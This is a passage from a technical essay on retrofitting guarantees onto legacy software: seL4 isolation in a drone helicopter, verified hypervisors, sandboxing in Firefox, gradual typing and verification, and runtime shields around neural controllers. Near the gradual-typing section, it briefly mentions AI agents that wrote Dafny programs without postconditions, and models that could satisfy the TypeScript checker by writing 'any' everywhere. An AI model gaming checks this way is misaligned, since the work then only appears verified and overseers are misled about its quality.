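The assumption about devices is easy to violate in a retrofit. A network card or camera can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a hostile driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a unit called an IOMMU, which engineers can use to restrict where each device may write, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified versions of the kernel take it into account. The same page lists a proof about the binary for a 32-bit ARM board but not for AArch64, where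 the guarantee appears to stop at the C code.

The proofs also apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core. Work on a version for several cores is under way.

### Retrofitting a helicopter

The best-known seL4 retrofit is of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. The retrofit was part of HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017 to protect vehicles from hacking. The aircraft team had 18 million dollars and four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, and included Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the group that created seL4.

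The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer controls the motors, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles camera-based navigation. The retrofit concerned the mission computer, whose software was originally one large application running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes the work in slightly simplified form.

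1. The engineers put the whole existing system, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This gave no extra security, since everything was still in one compartment, but it gave them a working system to start from.
2. They split the system into parts. The camera and WiFi software got one Linux virtual machine, and the mission manager and ground-station link got another. The network code became a separate component running directly on seL4. The engineers then added channels between the parts and kept them as narrow as they could.
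3. They rewrote the mission manager, the communications and the cryptography as separate components that also run directly on seL4. This removed Linux from underneath the critical code. The new components are in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, because rewriting it would have taken a lot of work for little benefit.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each compartment. Someone who controlled the network component could alter packets, but the packets are encrypted, so the attacker couldn't forge a command to the flight computer. Someone who controlled the camera's virtual machine could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

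Each virtual machine needs a monitor, a program that imitates the hardware for the guest system. On many systems the monitor is part of the trusted base, but seL4 gives each virtual machine its own copy, which runs outside the kernel. That copy has no more power over other compartments than the guest does, so nobody has to verify it.

The isolation also has to be configured correctly. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path the engineers never intended. So they described the components and channels in a short file, and the CAmkES tool generated the capabilities from it. CAmkES also generates a machine-checked proof that the capabilities allow the described connections and no others.

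Some steps in this argument were weaker. The proof for the program that hands out capabilities at start-up covered a model of the program, not its code. The proofs for the message-passing code covered only one type of channel. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the final step, from isolation between components to the claim that only authentic commands reach the flight computer, was argued informally.

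### The attacks in 2013 and 2017

In 2013 DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the original helicopter. Its designers had built it for safety but not for security, and the attackers gained enough access that they could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

The red team attacked the retrofitted version in February 2017, during a flight in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from malicious camera software and another from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers had all the code and documentation, could see all external communication, and started with root access to the camera's virtual machine, as though they had already broken into it. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter, and the pilot never touched the controls.

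This test was harder on the defenders than a normal attack, which would start from outside. It is good evidence that the isolation held against attackers who knew exactly where the boundaries were. It isn't evidence that the software within those boundaries improved, and Klein and colleagues expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities. In a public challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2021, nobody managed to take over a drone protected by seL4.

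Boeing's engineers did most of the re-engineering, using tools and components from the other partners. That is encouraging for a method that depends on specialised proofs, but they worked with the kernel's creators. The 2026 article *seL4* reports that most successful deployments so far came from close collaboration with those creators or from companies that hired several graduates of their university. The kernel has no file system, network software or drivers, so these must be supplied separately. Ready-made operating systems built on seL4 have begun to provide them. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped cars with the kernel since 2024.

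### Other places to put the wall

The helicopter's engineers put a new kernel under an old system, but SeKVM's verified core came from the old system itself. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), by Shih-Wei Li, Xupeng Li and colleagues, presents the design. KVM is a hypervisor, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and cloud companies use it to run many customers' systems on one computer. Normally, a bug anywhere in KVM or the surrounding kernel can expose every customer's data.

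Li and colleagues moved the few KVM operations that protect a virtual machine's memory and registers into a core of about 3,800 lines that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. The rest of KVM and Linux still operates the devices and schedules virtual machines, but it can no longer access their memory directly and must call the core for any operation that involves it. This separation let the researchers prove in Coq (now called Rocq) that the whole hypervisor protects the confidentiality and integrity of its virtual machines by reasoning only about the core. On application benchmarks, the new hypervisor was usually less than 10% slower than ordinary KVM.

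Unlike the seL4 proofs, these cover a machine with several processor cores. Jason Nieh, one of the researchers, told Columbia Engineering that this was a first for a real-world system. But Linux still carries the customers' network and disk traffic, so customers have to encrypt it themselves. Linux can also stop running a virtual machine.

Amazon similarly separated isolation from the rest of its cloud hypervisor. The Nitro Hypervisor had enforced the separation between customers since 2017, but it also contained drivers and business logic and was not designed for verification. Amazon wrote a new component in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that only enforces isolation. Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine sits beneath the old hypervisor, which still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run. The old hypervisor must now send the engine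 a request to carry out any operation that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks each request.

The engine's developers planned for verification from the start, so the engine itself isn't legacy code, but adding it under an existing hypervisor still retrofits the cloud service. The engine runs on all of Amazon's servers with the Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science puts the models and proofs at 330,000 lines of Isabelle.

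Becker, Chong and colleagues reported in 2026 that the proofs covered the engine's core requests for managing virtual machines, its power management, and part of its handling of memory faults. The proofs did not yet cover device management or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware.

A compartment can also be much smaller than a virtual machine. Firefox uses dozens of libraries written by other people to decode images, fonts and sound, and all of them used to run with full access to the memory of the browser process that displays the page. Shravan Narayan, Craig Disselkoen and colleagues built RLBox to confine them, as they described in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (2020). In the version that Firefox adopted, a compiler first translates the library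 into WebAssembly, a simple instruction format, and then into machine code. In the result, every memory access has the form

start of the compartment + a 32-bit offset

A 32-bit offset can't exceed about 4.3 billion, so if the browser reserves enough address space for the compartment, the library can't produce an address outside it, even if it miscalculates the offset.

Narayan and colleagues also tried putting each library in a separate operating-system process. Popular web pages took about 3% longer to load with compartments enforced in software and about 13% longer with separate processes. By early 2022 Firefox was confining five libraries, including Expat, the XML reader in which Claude later found a buffer overflow. Such a bug can still corrupt the library's own compartment but can't directly overwrite the browser's memory.

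RLBox came with no machine-checked proof. It relies on the compiler to confine a library's memory accesses to a sandbox, and on types in the browser's C++ code that force programmers to check values coming back from the library.

| System | What enforces the walls | Cost while running | What people have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines, mostly C | Messages take 10% to 20% longer than the hardware minimum | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and availability, on one core |
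| SeKVM | About 3,800 lines of C and assembly | Usually under 10% on applications | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | A small Rust component (size not announced) | Not announced | Correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the core requests |
| RLBox | A compiler and checks in C++ types | About 3% or 13% on page loading | Nothing |

The runtime overhead figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they suggest that slowdown is rarely a good reason to leave legacy code unconfined.

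### Harmful messages through a permitted channel

Isolation controls which components can communicate, but it doesn't stop a component that is allowed to send commands from sending a harmful one. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) points out that HACMS protected aircraft from malformed and unauthenticated messages, but not from harmful messages that were well-formed and authenticated. An attacker who takes over the ground station, or a disgruntled employee there, can send as many of these messages as they like.

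Many drones receive commands in a format called MAVLink. One of its more than 300 commands opens the parachute. According to the documentation for ArduPilot, a common autopilot, the drone must not be climbing when the parachute opens, but researchers found that the software didn't check this, and they opened the parachute during a climb.

Another attack uses the settings that control how a drone tilts. In the autopilot PX4, the maximum pitch rate is 220 degrees per second by default, and the ground station may raise it to 1,800. With two other settings high, a maximum of 221 was enough to crash the drone. Checking that the new maximum is within its permitted range would not catch this, because the danger comes from the combination of settings.

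To stop such commands, Amorim and colleagues add a monitor that checks each command's values and timing against rules. They still need seL4, because without it an attacker who controlled the drone's Linux network software could send the autopilot commands that bypass the monitor. They built the system for both autopilots in a simulator.

A component can also cause harm by sending nothing. If the helicopter's network component fails, the other compartments keep running but the ground station loses contact. A compartment might also use all the processor's time. A newer version of seL4 strictly limits each program's processor time, but the researchers don't expect to finish the proof for that version until 2027.

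### Leaks through timing

Two compartments with no channel between them can still affect each other's speed, because they may share a cache, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps recently used data. Suppose an encryption program reads one of two table entries, depending on one bit of its key. Reading that entry pushes some other data out of the cache. If an attacker's program on the same processor then takes longer than usual to read a piece of its own data, the attacker can work out which entry the encryption program read, and therefore the bit.

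Like most processor semantics, the one behind seL4's noninterference theorem has no clock, so the theorem doesn't rule this out.

An operating system can close some of these leaks by clearing the caches whenever it switches between compartments, and researchers are working to add this protection to seL4 and its proofs. However, Sison (2026) cites tests in which the x86 and ARM processors examined had no instruction for clearing much of the state inside a core, so some leaks could not be closed. Amazon avoids the problem by never letting different customers' virtual machines share a core or its nearest caches, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. This works in a data centre with hundreds of cores per server, but a drone with one small processor lacks the spare cores to do the same.

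### Narrow interfaces

All of these retrofits depend on interfaces that are narrow or that engineers can narrow. The helicopter's camera software needed to send the mission manager little more than some navigation data. A Firefox image decoder takes a compressed file and returns pixels, although Narayan and colleagues had to untangle data structures that some libraries shared with the browser.

Many legacy systems are hard to divide into isolated parts. If two halves of a program constantly update the same few hundred variables, putting them in separate virtual machines means either sharing all that memory, which removes the isolation, or replacing each update with a message. Smaller compartments contain faults better, but they take more work to build and spend more time communicating. Klein and colleagues say engineers may have to redesign a system first if its existing structure has no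 good places to divide it.

The property also has to be one that isolation can enforce. "Only authenticated commands reach the flight computer" depends mostly on which communication paths exist, so the helicopter's engineers needed to trust only the kernel, its configuration and a small cryptographic component. "The parachute never opens during a climb" depends on what the commands mean and what the drone is doing, so isolation alone can't enforce it. Klein and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink when a property depends on many trusted components or on large ones, because those must be verified too.

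A verified kernel can easily isolate a neural network, but it can't ensure that the network's output is correct. For example, a pedestrian detector takes in an image and returns an answer, and the kernel could guarantee that the detector affects the car only through that answer. The usual worry about a detector is that its answer is wrong. Since the kernel has to let the answer through, engineers also need to check it at run time.

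## Gradual typing and checks between typed and untyped code

The best-developed theory of boundary checks comes from programming languages, where the boundary separates code with type annotations from code without them. A type describes which values a variable may hold, such as whole numbers, text or functions. It is a weak specification, but a checker can verify it without anyone writing a proof.

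Python, JavaScript and Racket programs traditionally have no type annotations. The language tests values as the program runs, so a mistake such as adding a number to a list causes an error only when the program reaches that line. People who maintain a large untyped program often want types but can't annotate all of it at once. Gradual typing lets them annotate one function or one module (a file of related code) at a time, while the program keeps working. The language then checks the values that untyped code passes to typed code.

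### The dynamic type

*Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006) gives every variable without an annotation the dynamic type, written ?, which means the checker has no advance information about the variable's type. A type can also be partly known, such as int → ?, the type of a function that takes an integer and returns a value of unknown type.

An ordinary type checker may require an argument's type to equal the type that the function expects. Siek and Taha replaced equality with consistency, written ~, which compares only the known parts of two types:

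- Every type is consistent with itself.
- Every type is consistent with ?, and ? is consistent with every type.
- Two function types are consistent if their argument types are consistent and their result types are too.

By these rules, int → ? is consistent with ? → bool, but int is not consistent with bool. Consistency is therefore not transitive, because int ~ ? and ? ~ bool both hold. If it were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other through ?, and the checker would accept every program.

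If a program is fully annotated, the type ? never appears, so consistency is the same as equality. The checker then catches exactly the errors that an ordinary type checker would.

### Casts and wrappers

Suppose a music player contains these two Python functions:

```
def double(n: int) -> int:
    return n + n

def boost(volume):
    return double(volume)
```

Consider a function double, which is declared to take an int, and a function boost, which has no type annotations and returns double(volume). The checker rejects double("3") because text is not consistent with int. It accepts boost because volume has the unknown type ?, which is consistent with int. A gradually typed language therefore inserts a cast, which is a run-time test that a value has the expected type. In effect, boost now checks that volume is an integer before passing it to double.

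Suppose boost receives the text "3" from a settings file. Ordinary Python would compute "3" + "3" by joining the two pieces of text and return "33" without an error. With the cast, the program stops before double starts.

A function value is harder to check. Here is a typed function that takes another function as its first argument, along with an untyped function that someone might pass to it:

```
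def next_volume(step: Callable[[int], int], v: int) -> int:
    return step(v)

def quieter(v):
    if v > 0: return v - 1
```

Callable[[int], int] is Python's notation for int → int. When v is 0, quieter returns None, Python's empty value, so it doesn't really have this type. No cast can find this out in general when next_volume receives the function, because a method that worked for every function would also solve the halting problem. The cast therefore puts quieter inside a wrapper, which calls it and checks each result:

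```
def wrapped(v):
    result = quieter(v)
    if result is not an integer: stop with an error
    return result
```

The call next_volume(quieter, 5) returns 4, while next_volume(quieter, 0) stops with an error. Lists and arrays that can change may need wrappers too. Without them, typed code could share a list of integers with untyped code that later puts text in it.

Siek and Taha proved that any program their checker accepts produces a value of the expected type, stops with a cast error, or runs forever. The proof is machine-checked, but it covers a very small language.

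### Blame

When quieter returns None, the error occurs while next_volume runs, even though next_volume is correct. *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2009) shows how to assign such errors to the right side of the boundary. Each cast has a label, and when a cast fails, blame falls on either the value inside it or the code around it. If the value is a function, the function is blamed for a bad result, and the code that called it is blamed for a bad argument.

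Call one type more precise than another if replacing parts of it with ? produces the other. For types like those above, Wadler and Findler's theorem has two halves:

- A cast to a less precise type never blames the value inside it.
- A cast to a more precise type never blames the code around it.

The cast on `quieter` goes from `? → ?` to the more precise `int → int`, so the blame for any failure must fall on `quieter`. If typed code passes `double` to untyped code, the cast goes the other way, and the blame for any failure must fall on the untyped caller. In both cases, the side with the less precise types is blamed.

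A programmer partway through a migration can therefore use a failed check to find which boundary failed and which side broke the agreement. But the theorem takes the annotations as given. If a programmer adds "int" to a function that has always handled text, the checks will blame the untyped callers for the programmer's mistake.

### The gradual guarantee

Somebody adding types to a working program also wants to know that the annotations won't change its results. Siek, Vitousek and colleagues (2015), in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing*, proposed the gradual guarantee as a test of whether a language supports this. Take two versions of a program that differ only in their annotations, where one version's are less precise, and suppose that the more precise version passes the type checker. The guarantee has three parts:

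1. The less precise version passes the type checker too.
2. If the more precise version returns a value, the less precise version returns the same value, apart from any annotations inside it. If the more precise version runs for ever, so does the other.
3. If the less precise version returns a value, the more precise version either returns the same value or stops with a cast error. If the less precise version runs for ever, the more precise one does so too or stops with a cast error.

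Removing annotations is therefore always safe. Adding a wrong one can make the program fail the type checker or stop with an error, but can't make it return a different answer. A programmer who gets stuck can delete the latest annotations and go back to a version that worked.

Siek and colleagues proved the guarantee for a small language and showed that several larger ones break it. In TS\*, a typed layer for JavaScript, a framework might expect a function from bool to bool and receive an untyped function that returns its argument unchanged. The program works if both parts have types or neither does, but anyone who adds types to the framework first will see the program stop with an error even though it has no bug.

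Wrappers cause similar problems in Python. A wrapper is a different object from the one it wraps, so adding a type annotation can change the result of a test for whether two variables refer to the same object from true to false.

### The cost of a partly typed program

The gradual guarantee covers only a program's results, so adding types can still make the program far slower. Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016) measured this slowdown in *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* by testing every stage a migration could pass through. They used Typed Racket, in which programmers add types one module at a time. A program with n modules has 2ⁿ versions, since each module can be typed or untyped. These versions form a lattice, with the untyped program at the bottom and the fully typed one at the top, and each step up adds types to one module.

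One of the twelve test programs, suffixtree, finds the longest text that two strings have in common. Each of its six modules can be typed or untyped, which gives 64 versions. The fully typed version takes 0.7 times as long as the untyped one, because the compiler can use the types to produce faster code. But a programmer who starts by adding types to the "label" module makes the program 88 times slower. Adding types to "structs" next brings the slowdown to 104 times, and it stays near 100 through three more modules, until adding types to the sixth makes the program fast again.

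The results for some of the programs, relative to their untyped versions, were:

| Program | Modules | Running time with all types | Running time of slowest version | Versions at most 3 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sieve (prime numbers) | 2 | 0.99× | 114× | 50% |
| lnm (drawing graphs) | 6 | 0.28× | 1.1× | 100% |
| suffixtree | 6 | 0.72× | 105× | 9% |
| snake (a game) | 8 | 0.92× | 122× | 2% |
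| tetris (a game) | 9 | 0.97× | 117× | 25% |
| synth (sound synthesis) | 10 | 1.03× | 86× | 1% |
| gregor (dates and times) | 13 | 1.22× | 4.7× | 69% |

The slowdown depends on how often values cross the boundary between typed and untyped code and how much time each crossing adds. The sieve program has only one boundary, but finding the 6,666th prime creates nearly 45 million small functions that need wrappers when only one of its two modules is typed. In the slowest version of the snake program, checks took 98% of the running time.

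These percentages count every version equally, but a programmer can choose the order of a migration and convert closely connected modules together. Takikawa and colleagues allowed for this by counting the slow versions that were within two conversions of an acceptable one. Nearly all versions of tetris then counted as acceptable, but some versions of synth were still too slow. The programs were also fairly small. Typed Racket has commercial users, so some people evidently work around the worst cases. Still, a migration is hard to plan if adding correct types to one file can make the program a hundred times slower.

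### What later compilers recovered

Much of this overhead came from the compiler. *Sound Gradual Typing* (Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues, 2017) ran the same benchmarks on Pycket, an experimental compiler that translates a program while it runs. If a boundary check has just shown that a value is an integer, Pycket can skip the test Racket normally makes before adding it to something. Pycket typically removed more than 90% of the overhead. Its worst slowdown was just over 10 times, compared with nearly 70 times for standard Racket, which had itself improved since the earlier study.

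Another approach is to remove checks that provably never fail. Moy, Nguyễn and colleagues (2020) observed in *Corpse Reviver* that untyped code usually follows the types of the code it calls, even though nobody has checked that it does. Their tool treats the types at each boundary as a specification for the untyped module, explores the module using symbols in place of actual values, and removes every check that it proves unnecessary. On a dozen programs, this reduced the worst slowdown from 73.6 times to 1.6 times. In one of them, sieve, every check was unnecessary. The researchers left out benchmarks that their tool couldn't analyse, so the method may do less well on other programs.

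The problem is harder when programmers can annotate individual variables, because a boundary between typed and untyped code can then fall inside a function. In *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence*, Romero, Isla and colleagues (2025) compared their compiler, GrEv, with an earlier one, Grift. On a version of sieve, partly typed programs compiled with GrEv ran 5 to 9 times slower than ordinary Racket, while those compiled with Grift ran about 2 to 128 times slower. GrEv's performance depended much less on which annotations were present, but in its worst case on a program that draws three-dimensional scenes, it was still around 60 times slower than Racket.

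Automatically adding more type annotations can remove some casts, but it can also create new ones. If a value passes from untyped code to a newly typed variable and back, it crosses two boundaries that didn't exist before. *Efficient Selection of Type Annotations for Performance Improvement in Gradual Typing* (2026) therefore treats choosing which annotations to add as a separate problem.

A language can also avoid wrappers by making many small checks throughout the program. Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri (2019) measured the performance of this method in Reticulated Python, a gradually typed version of Python. Programs ran slower as they gained types, up to 6 times slower. This worst case is much milder than Typed Racket's, but finishing the migration doesn't restore the original speed. The researchers also designed an analysis that removes redundant checks.

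### Types without run-time checks

The most widely used systems have no boundary checks. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its compiler deletes them after checking the program. The types do not affect the JavaScript it produces, and by default the compiler produces it even if the program has type errors. Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, and separate tools such as mypy check them beforehand.

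TypeScript's design goals deliberately rule out both a "provably correct" type system and any reliance on types at run time. According to the documentation page *Soundness*, TypeScript tends to favour simplicity and usability because it has to support all existing JavaScript code. Erased types also cannot slow a program down or alter its results, whereas run-time casts can slow it down and often alter its results.

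Programmers lose the assurance that a value has the type its annotation gives. In the music player, mypy would accept boost, and Python would return "33" from a function annotated as returning an integer. The program might not fail until much later, in typed code that contains no mistake, and there would be no cast to blame. JavaScript and Python still prevent the memory errors that a wrong type can cause in C, but a proof about double that assumes n is an integer no longer applies to the running program. Programmers often restore part of the guarantee by writing their own checks for data arriving from files and networks.

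*Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* describes a compiler for a version of TypeScript that keeps the guarantee by combining stricter checks before the program runs with extra checks while it runs. Takikawa and colleagues report that fully typed programs were 6.5% slower on average with this compiler, but programs without annotations were 22 times slower. The slowdown would therefore be greatest at the start of a migration, before the developers see any benefit.

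### How many bugs types catch

Types find bugs even without run-time checks. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) tried to measure how many, using 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they retrieved the code from just before the fix, added type annotations by hand, and ran both TypeScript and Flow, a similar checker from Facebook. If a checker reported an error caused by the bug, they counted the bug as preventable. They found that each checker could have prevented about 15% of the 400 bugs.

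This figure could understate how much types catch, since it leaves out mistakes that developers found before committing their code. But the researchers chose annotations for code they knew to be faulty, and a programmer annotating a whole project might choose ones that expose fewer bugs. Judging whether a bug was preventable also took some interpretation. Gao and colleagues had more than one person assess 80 of the bugs for both checkers, and the assessors agreed on 138 of the 160 decisions.

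Companies have applied such checkers to very large programs. By 2019 Dropbox was checking about four million lines of Python with mypy, which some of its employees developed. A migration of this size shows that the method is practical, but it does not measure the benefit under controlled conditions.

Much of the work is writing the annotations, which language models can do. In 2023 Ming-Ho Yee and Arjun Guha tested three machine-learning systems, one of them a language model, on 513 JavaScript packages. With the best system, 69% of files passed the TypeScript checker, but only 21% of packages did. Models have improved a lot since then, but passing the checker is a weak test. TypeScript's "any" type corresponds to ?, so a model that writes "any" everywhere can satisfy the checker while specifying nothing, much like the agents that wrote Dafny programs without postconditions.

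Run-time checks would make automatic annotation safer. In a language that satisfies the gradual guarantee, a wrong annotation that passes the checker can at worst stop the program with an error. TypeScript doesn't check annotations at run time, so a wrong one can go unnoticed and mislead the next person or model that relies on it.

### Gradual verification

Types can't express a condition such as lo ≤ hi, but the same approach works for preconditions and postconditions. In 2018, Johannes Bader, Jonathan Aldrich and Éric Tanter proposed gradual verification, which lets a programmer write ? for any missing part of a specification. The verifier proves what it can. It assumes whatever else it needs, as long as this doesn't contradict the known parts, and inserts run-time checks for those assumptions. CCured had earlier combined proofs and run-time checks in a similar way for C pointers.

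Suppose an engineer has written the postcondition lo ≤ r ≤ hi for the function that limits x to the range from lo to hi, but has left ? as the precondition. The verifier can prove the postcondition without a run-time check if the function returns x. If the function returns lo or hi, the proof needs lo ≤ hi, which the verifier can't establish, so it checks this at run time. The call with x = 5, lo = 10 and hi = 0, which used to return 10, now stops with an error.

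Once the engineer adds the precondition lo ≤ hi, the verifier can prove all three cases and the function needs no checks. Callers must then ensure that lo ≤ hi. The verifier can easily prove this for a caller that always passes 0 and 100, but a caller that reads the limits from a file may need a check before the call. As engineers fill in more of the specification, proofs can replace more of the checks.

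*Gradual C0* (2022) describes a verifier of this kind for C0, a small, safe variant of C. The verifier's checks can depend on which branch the program took, as in the example, and can test whether code has permission to use a given piece of memory. To measure how much these checks slow programs down, the researchers adapted Takikawa and colleagues' method, starting with programs whose specifications were only ? and adding one condition at a time until the verifier could prove everything in advance.

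On average, Gradual C0's checks added 11% to 34% less overhead than checking the whole specification at run time. This reduction is modest, and a partly specified program can still have substantial overhead. The gradual guarantee held in thousands of partial specifications that the researchers sampled, which is good evidence that the tool satisfies the guarantee, but not a proof.

When a run-time check fails, a program that reads a settings file can usually stop with an error. A car travelling at 20 metres per second still needs an action to take, so a check on a neural controller often comes with a safe substitute. This arrangement is called a shield.

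## Runtime checks around a neural network

A shield lets engineers guarantee a system's safety without proving anything about the neural network inside it. They prove that the shield catches every dangerous choice in time and that the action it substitutes is safe, so the guarantee holds whatever the network does. Engineers used this approach before they used neural networks, on other software that was too complex to verify.

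### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design for vehicles and machines is the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex algorithm that Reluplex extends. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article, which Foo summarises in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but never add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

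Checking a vehicle's controller is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check the state that the command would lead to. A Simplex system has three parts:

- **The high-performance controller** normally operates the machine. Nobody has verified it, and it can be a neural network.
- **The safe controller** is simple enough to verify.
- **The switch** gives control to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the machine out of danger.

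The safe controller doesn't have to be good at the job, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. In a car, for example, the safe controller may only need to brake.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller comes from more than 25 years of use, not from a formal proof.

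### When the switch has to act

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but they take half a second to respond. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The switch must act when the wall is 50 metres away, because at 49 metres no controller with those brakes can stop the car in time.

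The recovery region is the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the system within its limits. This car is in the region at speed v if its distance to the wall is at least v/2 + v²/10, which is 15 metres at a speed of 10 and 105 metres at a speed of 30.

A real switch checks the state at intervals, so it must allow for what the network could do before the next check, as the cruise-control envelope does. If it checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the switch must act at about 53.4 metres.

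The case is easy when the only variables are speed and distance from a wall. For an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state such that the number never rises while the safe controller is running. The energy of a pendulum with friction has the same property. If every state with a number below some threshold is within the safety limits, the safe controller can keep the system below that threshold forever. According to Foo, Sha's method looks for the largest such region that is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and switches to the safe controller at its edge.

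An ellipsoid seldom fills the whole recovery region, so the switch sometimes takes control from the network when the system is in no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies describing this region as the main constraint on a good switching rule. A system can instead predict its possible future states as it runs, but a small processor may not have enough computing time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that somebody also has to work out the rule separately for each machine.

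Engineers also have to decide what happens after the system switches to the safe controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan and colleagues (2019) retrain the network while the safe controller is running, so that the network can resume control with less chance of repeating the mistake.

The network must not be able to overwrite the safe controller or use up its processor time. Sha lists both requirements among the properties to verify. A kernel such as seL4 can meet the first by isolating the controller from the network.

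### How to compute a shield

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the program's surroundings.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

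The algorithm treats this as a game between the controller, which can open or close the valve, and the tank, which can produce any flow the model allows. Each state of the game records the water level and how long the valve has been in its current position.

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
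4. In the remaining states, allow an action only if every possible result is also an unmarked state.

This game has 602 states. The shield enforces two limits that are not in the safety rule. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and closing it when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3.

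Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could force a violation, whatever the program did next. The shield is more cautious when the model is vague, because more environments fit a vague model.

The shield can either give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the program chooses it. Replacement suits a retrofit because it works on a network that has already finished training and has no information about the shield. The shield must then stay in place permanently, because the network may still choose unsafe actions.

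| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Car circling a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | Faster |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not reported | No change |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Same final performance, reached sooner |

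The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielding can also speed up learning, because the program spends no training time on driving into walls. But on a larger grid with a moving opponent, some shielded robots settled on a safe route that was longer than necessary.

These environments are small and artificial. In *Seaquest*, the network received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. A shield for a car has no simulator to read from. If it gets the distance to a pedestrian from a neural network, the guarantee depends on that network being right.

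Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from the code of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. It can handle slippery floors, where no action is completely safe, by using the probability that the robot ends up in lava and a threshold set by the user. Generating the model this way works so well because the grid world is itself a program, so the method doesn't carry over to physical environments such as roads, which have no source code.

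### Tests in flight

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough recent test of a runtime check on a full-sized aircraft. The team fitted a system called Guardrails to the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, and flew it with a human pilot five times in September 2024.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. As the aircraft flies, the software simulates this turn from the current state and records the smallest margin, h, by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

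command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

With β = 2, a margin of 3 gives the backup a weight of about 0.002, which is too small for the pilot to notice. A margin of 1 gives it 0.14, and at a margin of 0 the backup has full control. This gradual increase avoids the sudden takeover of an ordinary Simplex switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes blended designs as difficult to certify, but Singletary and colleagues proved that theirs keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits.

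The pilots tried to break those limits. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft within the required range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed towards the ceiling and then the floor. The researchers count all 14 test points as successes.

Another test set a maximum load of 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. In the model, the aircraft's load moves smoothly towards the commanded value without overshooting, so limiting the command should be enough to limit the load. In flight, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The excess was harmless, but it could not happen in the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

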